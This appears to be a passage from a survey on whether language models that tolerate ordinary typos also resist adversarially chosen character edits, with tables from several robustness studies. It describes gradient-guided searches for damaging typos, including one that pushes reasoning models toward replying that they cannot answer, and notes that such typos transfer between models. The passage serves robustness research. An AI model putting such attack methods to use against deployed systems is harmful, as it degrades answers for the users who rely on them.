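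Because reasoning makes answers longer and more expensive, Lee and Lee also built a system that uses it only when needed. They trained a simple classifier to recognize misspelled questions from the activations in one layer of the language model. If the classifier's estimate exceeds a threshold, the model reasons step by step; otherwise, it answers directly. The classifier also recognized types of letter error it hadn't seen in training. Compared with reasoning about every question, the system cut the average output length by about 37% and kept most of reasoning's accuracy gain on letter errors.

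Lee and Lee compared the classifier with a system that randomly chose the same number of questions to send to reasoning. They used only questions that all four models had answered correctly in their clean form. The two systems did about equally well at the lowest error rate, but at the highest, using the classifier raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points over random selection, depending on the model. The method requires access to the model's internal values, so developers who use a commercial model through an online service can't apply it.

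## Does tolerance of ordinary errors carry over to chosen ones?

Many language models lose only a few points of accuracy when one word in ten has an ordinary typo. The definitions of average-case and worst-case robustness partly answer whether these models would do as well if an attacker picked the typos. Answering the rest requires experiments that test the same model on both kinds of error.

### What the definitions settle

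By definition, a model that withstands every permitted edit also withstands random ones from the same set. The 200-edit example at the start showed that the reverse doesn't hold, but average-case results do put some limit on the worst case. Suppose every text has *N* permitted edits and a program picks one of them with equal probability. Let *μ* be the share of random edits that lead to a wrong answer, and *W* the share of texts for which at least one edit does. Then

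$$\mu\;\le\;W\;\le\;N\mu$$

The right-hand side holds because every text an attacker can break has at least one harmful edit out of *N*, so it adds at least 1/*N* to the average. With 200 edits and a 1% error rate on random typos, an attacker could succeed on 1% to 100% of the texts. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the attacker can succeed on at most 20%. To guarantee success on no more than 1%, the error rate would have to fall to 0.005%, or one error per 20,000 random typos, which ordinary test sets are too small to measure. With several edits per text, *N* becomes so large that the upper limit is useless.

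Safety against every edit in one set carries over to another set only for the edits they share. A model's average robustness also depends on which errors a program samples. Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge 15 English sentences with keyboard typos from MulTypo and 15 with arbitrary edits. On average, the judges found 10.0 of the MulTypo sentences natural and 4.8 of the others. The two kinds of typo also lowered models' scores by different amounts, although neither program selected edits by searching for a model's weaknesses.

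Experiments are needed to find out whether training a model on random or natural errors makes chosen edits less harmful, because the definitions of these errors don't determine what the model learns from them.

### Eight models and six kinds of test

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran the most complete experiment of this kind. They trained eight versions of their charCNN translation model on TED talks and tested each one on clean text and five kinds of damaged text. The training conditions were:

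- clean text
- natural errors, keyboard typos or full shuffles, each in a separate model, all made with Belinkov and Bisk's program
- a mixture of those three
- random edits, meaning letter changes, insertions, deletions and swaps
- chosen edits, which used the same four operations but let the model's gradients pick the most damaging edit for each word
- an ensemble, with half the altered text containing chosen edits and the other half natural errors or full shuffles

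Both the random and the chosen edits used the four operations in the same proportions as the natural errors in each language. The program made new chosen edits for every batch of training text, so that they still targeted the model's weaknesses as those changed. Training this way took about three times as long as ordinary training. The table gives the BLEU scores for French.

| Training text | Clean | Natural errors | Keyboard typos | Full shuffles | Random edits | Chosen edits |
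|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| Natural errors | 26.35 | 33.23 | 11.16 | 5.32 | 8.28 | 6.65 |
| Keyboard typos | 33.02 | 17.30 | 35.97 | 4.63 | 7.00 | 5.17 |
| Full shuffles | 36.06 | 18.54 | 8.31 | 36.10 | 8.76 | 7.14 |
| Mixture of those three | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
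| Chosen edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 |
| Ensemble | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 |

Training on natural errors raised the score on natural errors by 14 BLEU but on chosen edits by only 1.3. Training on chosen edits raised the score on chosen edits by 26.6 and on natural errors by 4.5. The ensemble scored well on both, at 30.01 and 30.27, because it had trained on both.

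The model trained on natural errors had learned a fixed list of misspellings and failed on almost any other, even when no attacker had picked the edits. It scored only 8.28 when the same four operations were applied at random.

### Random and chosen edits of the same kind

Comparing models trained on random edits with models trained on chosen edits is a better test of whether the choice matters, because both kinds of edit used the same operations in the same proportions.

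| Language | Training | Random edits | Chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Clean | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| French | Random edits | 32.62 | 13.60 |
| French | Chosen edits | 32.72 | 31.94 |
| German | Clean | 6.78 | 5.50 |
| German | Random edits | 27.35 | 10.79 |
| German | Chosen edits | 27.38 | 26.51 |
| Czech | Clean | 7.30 | 5.93 |
| Czech | Random edits | 19.67 | 8.60 |
| Czech | Chosen edits | 20.02 | 19.42 |

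In all three languages, training on chosen edits protected the model from random edits at least as well as training on random edits did. Training on random edits gave only between 20% and 31% of the gain against chosen edits that training on chosen edits gave.

That share is probably too low, because the attacks on the two models started from different text. To attack a model trained on noise, Ebrahimi and colleagues added the chosen edits to text that already contained that kind of noise. For the ensemble and the models trained on clean text or chosen edits, they started from clean text. They considered this fair to models with different training, but it meant that the model trained on random edits was tested on text with both random and chosen edits. The same problem affects the score of 6.65 for the model trained on natural errors. Running every attack on clean text would show how much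 of the gap remains.

The figures for chosen edits may also be too high. The cross-test used only the one-shot attack, the same kind as in training. A greedy or beam search might find combinations that the model hadn't learned to handle, so its worst-case score is unknown. Training on chosen edits also raised the model's score on random edits by almost 26 BLEU. Random edits don't depend on gradients, so the improvement can't be entirely due to making gradients useless to the attacker, as happens with some defenses that leave the harmful edits in place.

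### Why chosen edits helped with natural errors

Training on natural errors barely changed the scores on chosen edits in any language, and in Czech it lowered them by half a point. Training on chosen edits recovered 24% of the BLEU lost to natural errors in French, 31% in German and 16% in Czech.

The design of the experiment explains much of this asymmetry. The four operations could produce 70% of the natural errors in French, 80% in German and 64% in Czech, so the edits used to train a model on them came from a set that included most of the natural misspellings. The look-up tables of natural errors, however, contained only a tiny fraction of the possible chosen edits. Recovery was also greatest in German and smallest in Czech, matching the order of coverage, though three languages are too few to establish a pattern.

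Breadth of training may matter more for handling natural errors than deliberately choosing the edits. Training on random edits also helped with natural errors, raising the French score to 21.59, compared with 23.65 for chosen edits. This 2-point difference may be due to clean text, which Ebrahimi and colleagues mixed into the training with chosen edits but don't mention using in the training with random edits. The model trained on chosen edits scored 2.7 points higher on clean French, and natural errors left more than half of the French words intact, so its advantage on clean text could explain its lead. In German and Czech, too, it led by less on natural errors than on clean text.

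Training on a set that covers 70% of the errors recovered much less than 70% of the loss. One reason may be that the program never turned a word into another word in the vocabulary, whereas people often write the wrong homophone or verb ending. Scores on the synthetic tests were also higher when the training and test errors overlapped more. The model trained on chosen edits scored 31.18 on keyboard typos, which are letter changes, although it had not trained on keyboard typos as such. It scored only 7.78 on full shuffles, which can move many letters at once.

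These were small recurrent models, and the attack changed nearly every word. The pattern may not hold for a current model that receives one or two typos.

### Different defenses for different errors

A defense for classifiers can also help much more with one kind of error than another. Pruthi and colleagues found that training BERT on random edits made it slightly worse against chosen ones. In *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a Google team tested text encoders, which turn words into vectors for a classifier. The team tested each encoder on both random typos and attacks found by search.

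RETVec represents each of a word's first 16 characters as a 24-digit binary number. A small network then compresses these into a vector of 256 numbers. The team misspelled words from 157 languages and trained the network to give each word and its misspelling similar vectors. They also tested the binary numbers without the network to isolate the effect of this training.

The network made classifiers up to 15% more resilient to random typos. It helped much less against attackers, as the table shows for a small BERT model that sorts news by topic. The table's figures for attacks are averages over three search methods, each run on the same 1,000 texts.

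| Encoder | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece subwords | 89.8% | 25.8% |
| BPE subwords | 90.8% | 29.2% |
| Whole words | 89.4% | 32.3% |
| fastText (words and letter sequences) | 92.6% | 40.5% |
| RETVec without the network | 93.0% | 50.6% |
| RETVec with the network | 93.7% | 51.7% |

The network added 1.1 points under attack, not much more than the 0.7 points it added on clean text, so it helped mainly with ordinary errors. Replacing subwords with the binary numbers helped mainly with chosen errors. Bursztein and colleagues report that subword encoders remained competitive with the binary numbers until about 60% of words had random typos, but were more than 20 points worse under attack. The typo results are averages over four datasets and three kinds of classifier, while the attacks used only one of each, so the sizes of the gains aren't strictly comparable.

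The team also put RETVec into a version of Google's spam filter. That version caught 38% of the spam that the SentencePiece version had missed, at the same false alarm rate. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from handling disguised words, because RETVec may have improved the filter in other ways too.

Protection against one kind of attack doesn't necessarily extend to another. After Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT against chosen character edits, attacks that replaced whole words still succeeded 95.2% of the time, the same rate as for ordinary BERT. Training against word replacements lowered that rate to 71.4%, but it raised the success rate of one-character attacks from 64.0% to 67.3% and cut accuracy on clean reviews from 92.4% to 80.9%.

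### Choosing typos for language models

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, compared random typos with typos chosen by a search, using language models that reason step by step. The permitted edits were neighboring-key errors, doubled letters, missing letters and extra spaces, all of which people make when typing quickly.

The search looks for typos that make the model more likely to reply that it cannot answer the question. It uses gradients to find the most influential words, makes a batch of random typos in them, and keeps the one that most raises the probability of that reply. It repeats this until it has made the desired number of edits. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 38.6% with one edit, 27.1% with four, and 19.2% with eight.

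As a control, the team made four edits from the same list of typos but picked the words and letters at random. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K and two broader question sets, BBH and MMLU.

| Model | Clean | Four random typos | Four searched typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 47.5% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 45.3% | 45.0% | 37.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 49.8% | 49.2% | 40.1% |

Random typos lowered these models' scores by 0.3 to 2.6 points, in line with the small losses in later studies of ordinary errors. Typos chosen by search lowered them by 8 to 12 points. This is the clearest evidence that a language model can tolerate ordinary typos and still be vulnerable to chosen ones, because the number and types of edits were the same in both cases.

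The search picked both the words and the typos, so we can't tell from the comparison which choice mattered more. In the resulting test set, 48.9% of the edits were to nouns, and in the arithmetic problems the edits were often to words such as "many", "each" and "total". A typo in such a word would probably do more harm than average even if a program picked the letter at random, as one did in Sun and colleagues' test of BERT. The most common edit was an extra space, so part of the result concerns spacing rather than spelling.

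Gan and colleagues ran the search on Mistral and Gemma. They tested Vicuna with typos found on Mistral, so attackers don't always need access to the model they want to fool. The same typos did less harm to GPT-4. With eight edits, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88% to 81%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 72% to 58%. They attribute GPT-4's resistance to comprehension similar to a person's, but they tested only 100 questions from each collection. They also couldn't run the gradient search on GPT-4 itself, so typos chosen for that model might do more damage. They report no results for random typos on GPT-4, so we can't tell whether the searched typos harmed it more than ordinary mistakes would.

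In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen models on Wikipedia passages with altered tokens. At the same randomly chosen positions, they substituted either random tokens or tokens they had identified as damaging using gradients and direct testing.

When 5% of the positions could be changed, the smallest GPT-2's continuation differed from its original by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 with random tokens, and by 0.25 with chosen ones. At 30%, the figures were 0.57 and 0.64. Chosen tokens did more harm in all six models at both rates, so the choice of replacement matters even when the attacker can't choose the place. This gap is much smaller than the one between Gan and colleagues' random and searched typos, but the experiments aren't directly comparable. An unrelated token is far more disruptive than a typo, so a search has less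 room to make things worse. Chan and colleagues also tested keyboard typos, but only random ones.

### The argument from images

Research on images gives a reason to expect the two kinds of robustness to improve together. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* treats an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each of the *n* numbers that represent it. Random noise with standard deviation *σ* in every dimension moves the point a distance of about *σ*√*n*.

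Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear classifier. Noise pushes the image in a random direction, and only a small part of that push points toward the boundary. An attacker can put the whole push in that direction. If a share *μ* of noisy images gets a wrong answer, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

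where Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*μ*) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share *μ* of the curve lies. For *μ* = 1%, it is −2.33. With *σ* = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 away. A small color image has 3,072 numbers, so the noisy images are typically 5.54 away. An error rate of only 1% under large random noise thus implies an error about 24 times closer than the noise itself.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but when the researchers searched for the nearest errors of several image classifiers, most were about as far away as the formula predicts. A related theorem shows that, for a boundary of any shape, at least half of the noisy images lie within the distance *d* of an error. To raise *d* from 0.23 to 0.5, the error rate under the same noise would have to fall from 1% to about 1 in 3.5 million.

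Training results partly support a connection between tolerance of ordinary errors and tolerance of chosen ones. Adversarial training made image classifiers more robust to many kinds of random damage, and training on random noise gave moderate protection against attacks. But both methods did much worse than ordinary training on images with fog or low contrast. At the lowest contrast, the adversarially trained classifier got 55% right, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. In a handwritten-digit classifier, adversarial training protected against small attacks but did not improve performance under noise.

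Other work on images also suggests that geometry of this kind isn't the whole explanation. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated from real image collections how close errors must be to typical images, and concluded that this effect alone doesn't account for the vulnerability of existing classifiers. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between classes. Ordinary errors tended to lie near that boundary, on images that people also found harder, while attacks could find errors almost everywhere. Training with random noise removed roughly 90% of the errors that attacks could find, and most of the rest were near the boundary. So the same training can affect both kinds of error even when they look quite different.

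### Why text may behave differently

The image formula depends on an attacker being able to change thousands of numbers by tiny amounts. An attacker can't do this with letters, because there is no way to change an "a" by 1%. A chosen typo is as large as a random one. The attacker gains by picking from a long list of edits, so the inequality with *N* describes a single typo better than the distance formula does.

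*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) gives a version of the theorem for text-like data, in which each input has *n* parts drawn independently of one another. If a classifier gets a fixed share of such inputs wrong, an attacker can cause an error on almost any of them by changing a number of parts that grows only in proportion to √*n*. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) adds that an efficient algorithm can find such changes.

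Words in a sentence aren't independent, so the theorem doesn't apply to language as people write it. It can apply to noisy versions of one sentence if a program decides separately for each word whether and how to misspell it, but it isn't very informative about short texts. Ignoring the constant in front, √*n* is about 4.5 for a sentence of 20 words, which is more than a fifth of them, while for an image of 3,072 numbers it is about 55, or less than 2%. The theorem therefore can't explain why a single edit often fools a classifier.

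Tokenizers further weaken the comparison with images. Two noisy images that differ slightly give a classifier nearly the same numbers, but two misspellings that differ by one letter can split into different tokens with unrelated vectors, so a model may handle one correctly and fail on the other. Training on a random sample of misspellings therefore gives less reason to expect the right answer on misspellings outside the sample. Methods that give similarly spelled pieces similar vectors, such as BPE-dropout, might make text behave more like images here, but their original tests used random misspellings rather than chosen ones.
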